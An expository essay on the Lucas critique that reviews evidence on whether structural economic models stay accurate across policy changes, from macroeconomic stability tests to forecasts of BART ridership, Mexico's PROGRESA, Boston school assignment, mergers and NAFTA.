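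How much attention firms pay to the distant future when they set prices makes a large difference to what the Federal Reserve could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021. In standard models, promises about future interest rates would have lowered inflation at once, with little or no short-run loss of output. In a model whose firms pay less attention to the distant future, the promises would have had little effect. Both kinds of model fit the evidence on short-lived changes. So a structural model can fit everything economists have measured and still wrongly predict the effects of a policy unlike those in the record.

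### Kinds of shift

*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) sorts the causes of unstable parameters by origin: outside shocks such as a jump in energy prices, transformations within the economy such as a financial crisis, and the policy itself. When deciding whether to trust a model, it is more useful to ask how the change relates to what is in the model.

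In the mildest kind of shift, known variables take new values. For example, a bridge toll rises from $2 to $3 in a city where tolls have often changed. A reduced-form model that includes the toll as an input may handle this as well as a structural model. If the toll rises to $40, both models have to extrapolate, and the structural model has an advantage only if the form of its equations is still right at that toll.

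Other shifts change a mechanism in the model. For example, the city might replace a fixed toll with one that rises with traffic. The delivery robot's model has a separate equation for the toll, so the robot or its owner can replace that equation and keep the rest. This case best fits the claim that structural models stay accurate, but someone still has to notice the change and learn the new equation. Drivers will also respond to the new toll, so the traffic equation may need replacing too, unless it already describes how drivers choose their routes.

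A model may also lack the mechanism or variable that matters. If the city starts to require permits for the bridge and the robot's model has no variable for permits, the robot has no equation to replace. American forecasting models of the early 1970s had the same problem when oil prices jumped. Castañeda and Guerrero give the example of a fuel tax. A model may correctly describe how much less fuel people buy when it costs more, but leave out that the tax makes them expect hard times, care more about the environment or join a boycott against the government.

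A model that leaves out a mechanism can mislead people who rely on it. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes how Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams calculated the best monetary policy assuming that people have rational expectations, then tested it in a model where people have to learn from experience. The policy responded too weakly to inflation because it relied on inflation expectations staying steady.

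### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the remaining kind of shift, the model's own use changes the environment. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt studied it in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that results when people act on that model. A forecaster who keeps retraining on the latest data follows the rule

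next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if this rule returns the same model again.

Suppose a website publishes a forecast of the delay at the bridge, and drivers stay away when the forecast is high. If the actual delay averages 30 minutes minus half the forecast, a forecast of 22 leads to a delay of 19. The website retrains and forecasts 19, which leads to a delay of 20.5, then 19.75, and the forecasts settle at 20. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the delay averages 50 minutes minus 1.5 times the forecast, a forecast of 20 is still correct. But a forecast of 22 leads to a delay of 17, then 24.5, then 13.25, and each round of retraining makes the error bigger.

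Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence. Let ε be the most that the distribution of the data can move per unit of change in θ, where the distance between two distributions is the average distance the data points would have to travel to turn one into the other. The condition is

ε < γ/β

Here γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as θ varies, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or θ change. If the condition holds, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and after each round at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to that model remains. For squared error γ/β is 1, so retraining converges for the website with a response of 0.5, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence with a response of 1.5. The theorem also requires γ to be positive, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which one of the assumptions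 fails and retraining never converges.

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that result from its use, but it may not be the best model, because a different one might have led to data that are easier to predict. Kydland and Prescott's simulated government had a similar problem with its tax credits. A forecaster who knows how people respond does not have to retrain the model. With the formula for drivers' behaviour, the website can calculate the forecast of 20 directly.

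Sometimes many forecasts would prove correct, and even the right equations do not determine which one people will adopt. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, illustrates this with a market in which sellers hold back stock if they expect the price to rise. Let p be the difference between today's price and the normal one. With suitable numbers,

supply = −1.5p + (p − next period's expected p)

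demand = −p

If sellers expect the difference to halve by the next period, supply is −1.5p + 0.5p, or −p. That equals demand whatever p is, so any price today would clear the market, and the expectation can be correct on average in each case. The supply curve slopes the wrong way, and Farmer uses the example only as an illustration, but many fuller models with rational expectations also have more than one solution. To get a single solution, Farmer adds a rule for how people form beliefs from their previous forecast and the latest price. Farmer hoped this would explain why tests on British data had found a stable demand for money even though the process behind the money supply had changed.

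Delivery robots could face the same problem. Suppose a city's traffic lights favour whichever route carries more vehicles, and most of the vehicles are robots of the same make. The route the robots expect each other to take will then be faster, whether it is the bridge or a longer road. An inspector with a perfect copy of the robots' model of the city could not predict their route without also knowing how they form expectations about one another.

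## The record in macroeconomics

Economists can check the Lucas critique against history. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, changed how it ran monetary policy and began to fight inflation much harder. If the critique matters in practice, equations fitted to earlier data should have stopped predicting accurately at about that time, while equations built on preferences and expectations should have remained accurate.

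For a long time hardly anybody reported such a failure. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually none that supported the critique with data.

Ericsson and Irons also tested British money demand, the relation between how much money people hold and variables such as prices, incomes and interest rates. They tested for super exogeneity, which requires that the inputs behaved differently in different periods while the money demand equation kept the same coefficients. They concluded that the British data refuted the critique for this equation, and that numerous other studies had refuted it for other equations.

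A literature search can find only what economists have tried. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, concluded from the same survey that careful formal tests were rare, and set out to compare the two kinds of model directly.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking equations

Estrella and Fuhrer used quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997. To check that policy had changed, they fitted an equation for the Federal Reserve's interest rate to the years before the fourth quarter of 1979. Its typical error was 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 afterwards. Only one of their two formal tests found a break in the equation in 1979. Neither found one in 1982, when the Federal Reserve went back to its earlier operating procedures, or in 1987, when Alan Greenspan became chairman.

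They then compared two pairs of equations. The backward-looking pair, which is close to a small VAR, predicts inflation and output from their own past values and past interest rates. The forward-looking pair comes from theories in which firms and households optimise:

inflation = b₀ + expected inflation next quarter + b₁ × output gap

output gap = c₀ + expected output gap next quarter + c₁ × (interest rate − expected inflation)

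The output gap is the percentage difference between actual output and what the economy can normally produce.

The forward-looking equations fitted the data very badly. Their R², normally the share of the variation an equation accounts for, was −0.05 for inflation and −0.08 for output, compared with 0.81 and 0.90 for the backward-looking equations. A negative value means that predicting the average every quarter would have been more accurate. R² is not quite the right measure for the method Estrella and Fuhrer used on the forward-looking equations, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

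Testing the equations one at a time gave only one weak sign of instability, in the forward-looking inflation equation. Testing them jointly gave clearer results. The correlations in the table are between what happened each quarter and what each model predicted one quarter earlier, using coefficients from before the 1979 break. The p-value is the probability of differences between the two periods at least as large as the actual ones if the coefficients had never changed.

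| Model | Inflation: correlation before and after the break | Output gap: correlation before and after | p-value for stability across 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.80, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Forward-looking | −0.75, −0.90 | 0.25, 0.18 | below 0.0001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.0015 |

The backward-looking model, the kind Lucas criticised, passed the stability test, while the two forward-looking models, the kind he recommended, failed. But these failures are weaker evidence against the forward-looking models than the p-values suggest. In the simpler one, only the constants had shifted, though the model fitted so badly that a change in the other coefficients would have been hard to detect. For the version with persistent shocks, the p-value rose to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer corrected for the small sample. When they estimated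 the date of the break from the data, they also found one in the backward-looking model, in 1983, with a p-value of 0.019.

This is good evidence that deriving an equation from optimising behaviour does not make it stable. It shows little about whether a correct structural model would have stayed stable, because a model with a negative R² is very unlikely to be correct.

### Why VARs looked stable

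By 2000 economists had two sets of results that seemed to conflict. Most estimates of the Federal Reserve's policy rule showed a large change around 1980, while VARs and similar models often passed stability tests. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) tried to reconcile these results by simulating an economy built so that the critique holds. People in it look ahead, the central bank changes its rule halfway through, and everybody understands the new rule at once. Rudebusch then fitted backward-looking equations to the simulated data, as an econometrician who knew none of this might.

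The rules came from published estimates. John Taylor, for example, estimated that the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987. Rudebusch had to increase these numbers to 1.1 and 2.1, because the simulated economy is unstable if the central bank raises rates by less than inflation rises.

He simulated 5,000 histories of 240 quarters for each combination of three pairs of rules and three degrees of forward-looking behaviour. He then applied the Chow test, which compares the errors of one equation fitted to the whole history with those of separate equations fitted to each half. With the usual settings, the test finds a break in 5% of histories where nothing has changed. Where policy had changed, it found one only slightly more often, in a median of about 6% of histories and at most 16%.

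Rudebusch attributed this to a weak link between policy and the fitted coefficients. In his model, raising the real interest rate by one point directly lowers output in the next quarter by only 0.09%, so the details of the central bank's rule have a limited effect on what people expect. In a simplified version, where households and firms give some weight to the past and some to the future, moving from a weak rule to one that responded much more strongly to both inflation and output lowered the coefficient of output on its own previous value from 0.92 to 0.88. When people were far more forward-looking than the evidence supports, the same change lowered it from 0.65 to 0.37. The size of the interest-rate effect also mattered a good deal. When Rudebusch raised it from 0.09 to 0.2 in the full model, the Chow test found the break in up to 45% of histories.

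On this view, the critique is correct, but its effect is small for the policy changes the United States has experienced. Rudebusch did not extend this conclusion to rules outside that experience. He also left constants out of the simulation, although he acknowledged that a lower inflation target would change the constant in the inflation equation. Estrella and Fuhrer had found their largest breaks in that constant.

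Jesper Lindé had reached the opposite conclusion from simulations in 2001. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, he found that tests for super exogeneity cannot detect the Lucas critique in small samples even when it matters. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's simulated economy did not move like the real one and that its central bank controlled the money supply instead of the interest rate.

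### What the usual tests miss

Lubik and Surico (2006) replied in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* without relying on Lindé's model. They simulated an economy much like Rudebusch's, but kept a weak early rule in which the central bank eventually raises its rate by only 0.4 points per point of inflation. If people under such a rule come to expect higher inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, they spend more, and inflation rises as they expected. The economy can then follow many paths, whereas the later rule, with a response of 1.5 points, allows only one.

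The change of rule made the simulated economy much less volatile. The typical error of the fitted output equation fell from 1.79 to 0.88, and that of the inflation equation from 1.55 to 0.65, although the underlying shocks were as large as before. The Chow test assumes that errors have the same typical size in both periods. When they don't, it measures changes in the coefficients against the wrong amount of noise.

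Lubik and Surico simulated 20,000 histories of about 36 years each. The standard test detected the break in the inflation equation in 9% of them and the break in the output equation in 3%. When they rescaled each period's data by the size of its errors, the detection rates rose to 45% for inflation and 17% for output. In US data from 1960 to 2005, the Chow test found no clear break when they did not specify the break date in advance, but a test that allows for changing error sizes found breaks in the equations for output, inflation and the interest rate. The best estimates of the break dates were 1983 for output, 1981 for inflation and 1980 for the interest rate.

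These dates fit Volcker's change of policy, but the economy may instead have become calmer in the early 1980s because it was hit by smaller shocks. When Lubik and Surico simulated this explanation, smaller shocks reproduced the calm but left the persistence of inflation almost unchanged, whereas it fell sharply in US data. The change of rule cut persistence from 0.69 to 0.29. This supports the critique, but only if the early rule was weak enough to allow many paths. When Lubik and Surico simulated a change from 1.5 to 2.5, where both rules are strong enough to rule this out, even the corrected test detected the break in the inflation equation in only 23% of histories.

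These detection rates also determine how strongly a passed test supports stability. In the main simulation, the inflation equation passes the Chow test in 91% of histories with a change of policy and in 95% of histories without one. A pass therefore barely raises the odds that the equation was stable, multiplying them by 0.95/0.91, or about 1.04. With the corrected test, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.55, or 1.7, and a failure multiplies the odds of a break by 0.45/0.05, or 9. If an evaluator runs an AI agent through a few trials before and after an environment shift and finds no significant difference, they have to do the same calculation before calling the agent stable.

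Rudebusch did not think weak tests were to blame, because the same tests had detected breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule and in several structural models. But a test that reliably detects changes in one equation can miss most changes in another. In Lubik and Surico's simulation, the Chow test found the change in the interest-rate equation in 91% of histories, ten times as often as it found the change in the inflation equation.

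A low detection rate also doesn't imply that a change was small. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated two variables that each depend on the previous values of both. Halfway through, he reversed the sign of nearly every coefficient. For example, a rise of 1 in the first variable, which had lowered the second by 0.2 a quarter later, now raised it by 0.2. With 120 quarters of data, the test detected the change less than 25% of the time. A policymaker who relied on an equation fitted to the whole period would sometimes have got the direction of an effect wrong. The best support for using old VARs is therefore Rudebusch's direct comparison of coefficients, which showed small differences, rather than the fact that the VARs passed their tests, though the value of that comparison depends on how realistic his simulated economy is.

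The flattening of the Phillips curve may be an example of a policy change breaking a fitted relation. *Seventy Years* reports an argument by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro that a central bank which offsets swings in demand removes the movements that make inflation and output rise together. The remaining movements come largely from cost shocks, which push inflation and output in opposite directions. The fitted slope then flattens even if firms set prices as they always did, much as the coffee line was flat because it mixed buyers' behaviour with sellers'.

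Even a powerful test covers only changes that have already happened. When Engle, Hendry and Richard defined super exogeneity in 1983, they wrote that invariance to future changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted".

### Deep parameters that move

The parameters of structural models have also been unstable. Rudebusch cites two examples. He, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel tested an investment equation based on optimising firms in 1996 and rejected the hypothesis that its parameters were stable. Daniel Swaine rejected stability for a model of the whole economy.

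In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez used a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard structural model of a whole economy, built from optimising households and firms. They let its parameters drift over time and let the people in the model know about the drift. On US data, they found strong evidence of drift in the Federal Reserve's rule, which is not considered a deep parameter, but also in the parameters for how often firms and workers reset prices and wages. These price and wage parameters moved with inflation.

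Many DSGE models assume that a firm can change its price with the same probability every quarter, whatever the economic conditions. If the probability is 25%, a price lasts four quarters on average. With inflation at 2%, a price loses about 2% of its real value in that time, and few firms would mind. At 10%, many would reprice sooner, so the probability depends on the regime, like the weight λ in Lucas's spending equation. A modeller can instead assume a fixed cost of changing prices and derive the probability from it, but whether that cost stays the same across regimes is also an empirical question.

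This undermines the practice of calling a parameter deep because of its place in a theory. Structural models still have an advantage over VARs, because a modeller who finds that the repricing probability moves with inflation knows which assumption to replace.

### Forecasts within a regime and across a break

Most comparisons of forecasting accuracy cover the next few quarters of an economy that changes little. DSGE models have done respectably in these comparisons. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters showed in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007) that their model could compete with VARs in predicting data it had not been fitted to.

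In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found that a DSGE model forecast inflation and growth very poorly in the calm decades before 2008, and that statistical models and expert judgement did just as poorly. Good central banking might be the reason. If a central bank offsets every swing in inflation that it can foresee, only the unforeseeable ones remain, and even a perfect model of the economy would forecast inflation little better than always predicting the target. Equal accuracy in such a period is therefore no evidence about which model has the mechanisms right.

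Hendry traced systematic forecast failures mainly to changes in the average level of a series. Other changes can be hard to detect from forecast errors. Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, and 80% of any departure from that average remains a quarter later. A model fitted to this record forecasts 3.6% after a quarter of 4% inflation, and 0.4% after a quarter of 0%. If the average stays at 2% but only 30% of a departure now remains, the outcomes in these two cases will average 2.6% and 1.4%. The first forecast is a point too high and the second a point too low, so the errors cancel over time and nobody may notice that the economy works differently.

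If the persistence stays at 80% but the average rises to 6%, the model's forecast for the next quarter will be too low by 0.8 points on average, and its forecast for a year ahead by about 2.4 points, for as long as the forecaster keeps the old average. A crude rule that next quarter's inflation will equal this quarter's starts with the same average error, but that error then shrinks to 0.64, 0.51 and so on towards zero. Hendry argued that rules of this kind win forecasting competitions because they recover quickly, although they don't model causes.

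Lucas argued that a model can forecast well and still be unable to evaluate policies. Hendry's argument implies that a model can also forecast badly and still evaluate them correctly. For example, the model with the outdated average may still be right about the effect of a tax cut. Hendry also suggested that sensible people would use such crude rules themselves. Their rules would then stay the same when policy changed, and the Lucas critique would no longer apply. This is plausible when inflation drifts up for reasons that few people understand, but less plausible when a temporary tax surcharge has a publicly announced end date.

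When the 2008 crisis came, many DSGE models had no role for trouble in the financial system. *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide, 2015) used a model that did, of a type that existed before the crisis, and estimated it with data up to the third quarter of 2008. Once the fourth quarter's jump in financial stress was added, the model predicted a sharp fall in output and a modest, drawn-out fall in inflation, which is roughly what followed. The model did not predict the crisis itself, and Del Negro and his coauthors chose it knowing that finance had mattered. But it could predict the consequences of an unusually large disturbance from its first signs, as a structural model should be able to do if it contains the relevant mechanism.

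Forecasters with access to every kind of model greatly underestimated the inflation that began in 2021. In December 2020, the median projection of Federal Reserve policymakers was that consumer prices would rise by 1.8% during 2021, but they rose by more than 5%. A year later, the median projection for 2022 was 2.6%, and prices again rose by more than 5%. On Hendry's account, forecasters who keep assuming a return to the old average should make large errors in the same direction, as they did in these two years.

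### Language models and simulated histories

Economists have recently tried large language models as forecasters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Faria e Castro and Leibovici had Google's PaLM model forecast inflation for dates between 2019 and 2023, as if it had only the information available at the time. Its squared errors were smaller than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. Its forecasts also returned more slowly to 2%, which was useful in the years when inflation stayed high.

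Faria e Castro and Leibovici call these forecasts "in-sample", which is a serious limitation. A model trained on text from after an event may have absorbed the outcome, and telling it to ignore that outcome may not work. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by collecting ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time. These were largely inaccurate and out of date. When the paper instead used prompts to recreate past dates, the forecasts were about as good as standard benchmarks. This contrast is evidence that backtests overstate how well language models forecast. A later model that looks up current data might produce more up-to-date forecasts, but its results on past dates would be just as hard to trust.

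Chib and Tan (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, combined the structural and reduced-form approaches. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, needs far more data than the 312 quarters of US history they had, so they simulated more. They estimated a DSGE model on the 50 quarters up to 1959, drew 10,000 sets of plausible parameters, and simulated 1,000 quarters with each, for a total of 10 million. They then trained small transformers on batches of 90% simulated and 10% real data. The real data came from 1960 to the third quarter of 2017.

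Each transformer takes as input the last four quarters of seven series, including inflation, output growth and the interest rate, and predicts one of them for the next quarter. Chib and Tan divided the range of each series into ten bins, and the transformer predicts a bin rather than an exact number. They tested the forecasts on the 31 quarters up to mid-2025, which include the pandemic and the inflation that followed. The transformers performed well on all seven series, and their wrong answers were usually in a neighbouring bin. They did better on inflation, interest rates and hours worked than on growth rates.

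Inflation and interest rates move slowly, so a forecaster who repeats the latest bin will also often be right. The top bin has no upper limit, so a forecast can count as correct without distinguishing high inflation from extreme inflation. Because the transformer receives each new quarter's data before predicting the next quarter, it could follow the rise in inflation after 2021 without having predicted it in advance.

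The simulated data are also limited because Chib and Tan varied the structural parameters between artificial histories but kept them fixed for all 1,000 quarters within each one. The transformers could learn from these data how economies with different structures behave, but not what happens in the quarters after a structure changes.

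## Structural forecasts of policy reforms, checked against what happened

Macroeconomic policy regimes seldom change, and when they do, much else changes too. Economists who study households and firms have more reforms to examine, and they can often see the results within a year or two. In a few cases they estimated a structural model before a reform, or without data on anyone it affected, and later compared the model's forecast with what happened.

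### A railway that did not exist yet

Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed local commuters about how they got to work. They assumed that commuters care about features such as travel time and cost, and estimated how much these matter from choices between cars and buses. They could then forecast how many people would take the new trains by treating the railway as another combination of the same features.

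Their model, the multinomial logit, gives each way of travelling an average value V. With a train added, the share of commuters who take it is

P(train) = exp(V of train) / [exp(V of car) + exp(V of bus) + exp(V of train)]

If V is 0 for the car and −1 for the bus, 73% of commuters drive and 27% take the bus before the train exists. If the train's features give it a V of −1.5, it gets 14% of commuters, the car's share falls to 63%, and the bus's share falls to 23%.

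In his Nobel lecture, McFadden reported the outcome for 631 commuters. The model had forecast that 6.3% would use BART, and 6.2% did. The official 1973 forecast, from an older kind of model based on traffic flows between districts, was 15%. But the standard error of McFadden's forecast was 2.5 percentage points, so a miss of several points would not have been surprising. Pathak and Shi (2017), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, quote McFadden's remark that the team was "lucky to be so accurate".

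The model was much less informative about individuals. It had given the 39 people in the sample who did take BART an average probability of 29% of doing so. That is well above the 6.3% for the whole sample, but it still means that, on average, the model rated these commuters as more likely to travel some other way. Errors about individuals largely cancel in a total, which is all a transport planner needs. This doesn't help an inspector who wants to know which route one delivery robot will take.

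The formula also assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of customers from each old one. In the example, the train takes 14% of drivers and 14% of bus passengers, although a real train might appeal more to people who already use public transport. The BART results may reflect this. The model forecast that 14.9% would take the bus and 55.8% would drive alone, and the actual shares were 12.2% and 59.9%, though both gaps are within the forecasts' standard errors.

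### A school subsidy, forecast from families who never got it

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The payments came to about a quarter of family income on average. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 rural villages to start first and used the other 186 as a control group.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to forecast the programme's effect without data on any family that had received a payment. They used data from the control villages in 1997 and 1998, and from the other villages in 1997 only. Their published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), kept this design. In the model, a couple decides every year whether to have another child and whether each of their children will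 go to school, work or stay at home. The couple values consumption, children, schooling and their children's free time, and considers how today's choices affect later years.

None of these families had faced a subsidy, but they had faced different wages for child labour. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, explain why that can be enough, using a welfare benefit as their example. Applied to schooling, the argument starts from a family's budget. Let y be the parents' income, w the wage a child could earn and b the subsidy, and let s be 1 if the child goes to school and 0 if the child works. Then

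spending = y + w(1 − s) + bs = (y + b) + (w − b)(1 − s)

The right-hand side is the budget of a family with no subsidy, a higher income and a lower child wage. For example, a family whose parents earn 12,000 pesos, whose child could earn 3,000 and whose school subsidy is 2,000 can spend 14,000 pesos with the child in school or 15,000 with the child at work. An unsubsidised family with an income of 14,000 and a child wage of 1,000 has the same two options. An economist can therefore look at how often such unsubsidised families send their children to school.

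The argument holds only if parents treat a peso from the subsidy like a peso from a child's work. The French experiment with debit cards gives reason to doubt that people always treat money this way. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, estimated a model using data from the subsidised villages. Todd and Wolpin point out that a model estimated on such data can allow the two kinds of income to have different effects, which their own method rules out.

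The model's forecasts of 1998 attendance in the subsidised villages were accurate to within one percentage point. For girls aged 12 to 15 it predicted 74.9%, and the actual figure was 74.4%. For boys it predicted 77.1%, and the actual figure was 76.3%. The model was less accurate about how much the subsidy raised attendance, which was what the government wanted to know. Girls' attendance was 7.9 points higher in the subsidised villages than in the control villages, or 10.3 points higher after allowing for the pre-programme difference. The model estimated an effect of 10.1 points for the same villages. For boys the corresponding differences were only 3.8 and 3.1 points, but the model predicted about as large an effect as for girls. Its forecast of boys' attendance was still close because it also underestimated their attendance without the subsidy.

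The experiment was also too small to be a demanding test of the model. Todd and Wolpin used only families without land, which left 223 girls and 262 boys aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages. The standard error of the 7.9-point difference for girls would be about 4.6 points even if each child's attendance were independent of the neighbours'. Any forecast from zero to 16 points would have been within the usual margin of error. The miss for boys is inconclusive for the same reason. When Todd and Wolpin included families with land, the measured effect was about as large for boys as for girls.

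### Machine learning on the same experiment

Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, trained five standard algorithms on the unsubsidised families and used them to predict attendance in the subsidised villages. CART and C4.5 each build a single decision tree, random forest and AdaBoost combine many trees, and LASSO is a regression that drops uninformative variables. Averaged over eight groups of children, the error for each of the five was between 2.2 and 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the structural model. Chen concluded that the Lucas critique may not matter much in practice for this kind of policy.

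The forecast errors for the six groups of older children suggest a different interpretation. They are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Children in subsidised villages, 1998 | Structural model | CART | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | +0.5 | +4.1 | +5.8 |
| Boys 12–15 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +3.4 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | +0.9 | +2.7 | +4.3 |
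| Boys 12–15, behind in school | +1.3 | −4.0 | −0.9 |
| Girls 13–15, behind, finished primary school | +7.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Boys 13–15, behind, finished primary school | +8.4 | −5.7 | 0.0 |

The structural model lost because of the last two groups, which contained 66 girls and 96 boys in Todd and Wolpin's data. Over the other six groups, including the two of younger children, its average error was 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 to 3.0 for the algorithms.

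A more serious problem is that two of the winning algorithms, CART and C4.5, captured no effect of the subsidy, according to Chen. Their inputs included no payment for attending school, so the subsidy could register only as extra family income. CART's forecasts were close because other errors happened to offset the missing effect. In 1997, before the payments began, it estimated attendance among boys aged 12 to 15 in these villages at 80.2%, when the true figure was 73.2%. A year later it predicted 77.6%, and the true figure was 77.0%. CART therefore predicted a fall of 2.6 points, but attendance rose by 3.8.

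An algorithm that treats the subsidy only as income would give the same forecast for an unconditional grant. The structural model can distinguish the two because only a payment for attendance reduces what a family gives up by sending a child to school.

The structural model did clearly better in Chen's other test. Starting from what was known when each couple married, the models simulated income, births and schooling up to the survey. For the control villages in 1997, the structural model's predictions were within 8 points of actual attendance in every group. For boys who had finished primary school but were behind, CART's prediction was 39 points too low and random forest's was 33 points too low. Chen attributes these errors to poor predictions of income, pregnancies and repeated grades, which accumulate from year to year. The models had already used these families' data, so the test shows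 which models stay accurate over a long simulation but provides little evidence of how well they predict the effects of a reform.

### Right preferences, wrong applicants

Families in Boston rank public schools, and a computer assigns places using the rankings, priorities and a lottery. Until 2013 the city had three large zones, and a family could choose from the schools in its zone, schools within a mile of home and a few others. The city then replaced the zones with a list of schools for each address. The average applicant for K1, the optional first year of kindergarten, lost 16 schools, gained 3 and kept 9.

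Parag Pathak and Peng Shi forecast the effects at the city's request, and published updated forecasts before families made their choices in 2014. They used McFadden's logit model, in which the value a family placed on a school depended on its distance, test scores and racial mix, whether a sibling went there, and several other features. According to the 2013 estimates, a white family in a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 would prefer the nearer of two otherwise identical schools about 63% of the time if the other was a mile further away. A more flexible version, in which tastes also varied between similar families, produced almost identical forecasts.

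The competing forecast used a rule of thumb with no parameters to estimate. Under this rule, children stay at their current school if they have one, then follow their siblings, then go to a language programme if they need it. After that, families choose the school with the best official rating, with ties going to the nearest one.

The revised *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2018) compares the forecasts with the results in 14 neighbourhoods. "Access" in the table is the chance that a child who wants a highly rated school gets one. K2 is the first compulsory year. Each figure is the typical error for one neighbourhood, calculated as the root mean square across all 14.

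| | Logit, forecast applicants | Rule of thumb, forecast applicants | Logit, actual applicants | Rule of thumb, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 access, percentage points | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| K2 access, percentage points | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| K1 children without a place | 5.9 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| K2 children without a place | 11.0 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The logit model did better than the rule of thumb for K1, but for K2 the rule of thumb was slightly better on both measures. The main reason was a bad forecast of who would apply. Pathak and Shi had expected 1,482 children to continue into K2 from a lower grade, with a standard error of 30, but 2,051 did. They had also expected 31% of K2 applicants to qualify for English-language support, but only 15% did.

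Pathak and Shi traced the first error to a misunderstanding of how the school system relabels programmes when children move up a grade. The second error arose because a different office had changed the language test, which surprised even the officials they were working with. New applications also fell after years of growth, perhaps because there were fewer young children or because more families chose schools outside the system. A larger model that included the decision to apply might have captured a shift to outside schools.

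When the forecasts used the actual applicants, the logit model matched or beat the rule of thumb on every measure. The rule's forecast of K2 access got worse, because its mistakes about families' choices had been offsetting the mistakes about who would apply. Pathak and Shi also re-estimated the logit model on the choices families made after the reform. Some coefficients changed a good deal (the one for distance went from −0.40 to −0.56), but the forecasts of the outcomes the city cared about hardly improved.

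The errors in applicant numbers could have changed the city's decision. Pathak and Shi compared eight plans in pairs and checked the forecast rankings against those from a logit model estimated on the new choices and applied to the new applicants. The original forecasts ranked 16% of pairs in the wrong order, while the rule of thumb got 32% wrong. With the correct applicants, the old logit model got only 5% wrong. Seven of the eight plans were never used in 2014, so the standard for comparison is itself a model's forecast.

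Of these cases, Boston is the most like the inspector's problem with the delivery robots. An inspector who has an exact copy of the model the robots use to choose routes may still forecast traffic on the bridge badly without a good forecast of the next day's orders.

### Mergers and free trade

Competition authorities use structural models to predict whether a merger will raise prices. Suppose two firms each make one product at no cost, and each sells 12 − 2 × its own price + the other's price. If each firm maximises its own profit, both charge $4. If they merge, the new owner charges $6 for both products, because some of the customers lost by one product buy the other. This forecast assumes that the firms set prices independently before the merger. If they had already been coordinating their prices at $6, the merger would not have changed prices.

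In a 2006 paper, Craig Peters checked merger simulations against five American airline mergers of the 1980s. The simulation predicted that fares would rise by about 6% after Continental merged with People Express, but fares rose by about 29%. For Northwest and Republic, it predicted a rise of about 20%, and the actual rise was about 7%. Peters found that much of the error came from changes in costs or in how the airlines competed, which the simulations held fixed. Because the mergers altered these mechanisms, the forecasts could be wrong even if the model of demand was right.

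The forecast in a later case was more accurate. Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven (2016) studied a merger between two sellers of painkillers in Sweden, after which both raised their prices by about 40%. Their simulation correctly predicted a large increase, but wrongly predicted that the smaller firm would raise its prices by more than the larger one.

The models that economists used to forecast the effects of NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, did much worse. Timothy Kehoe (2005) compared three of them with the data. One, by Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern, predicted that Canada's exports would grow by 4.3% relative to its GDP, but they grew by 52.9% between 1988 and 1999. US imports, measured the same way, grew by 29.9% rather than the predicted 2.3%. NAFTA was not the only cause of this growth, but the models also predicted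 poorly which industries would gain most.

Kehoe found that much of the new trade was in products that the countries had hardly traded before. The usual models could not predict this, because they scale up existing trade. If a tariff cut raises imports of a product by 20%, imports of $100 million become $120 million, but imports of zero stay at zero. The models had no equation for a firm's decision to start exporting in response to NAFTA.

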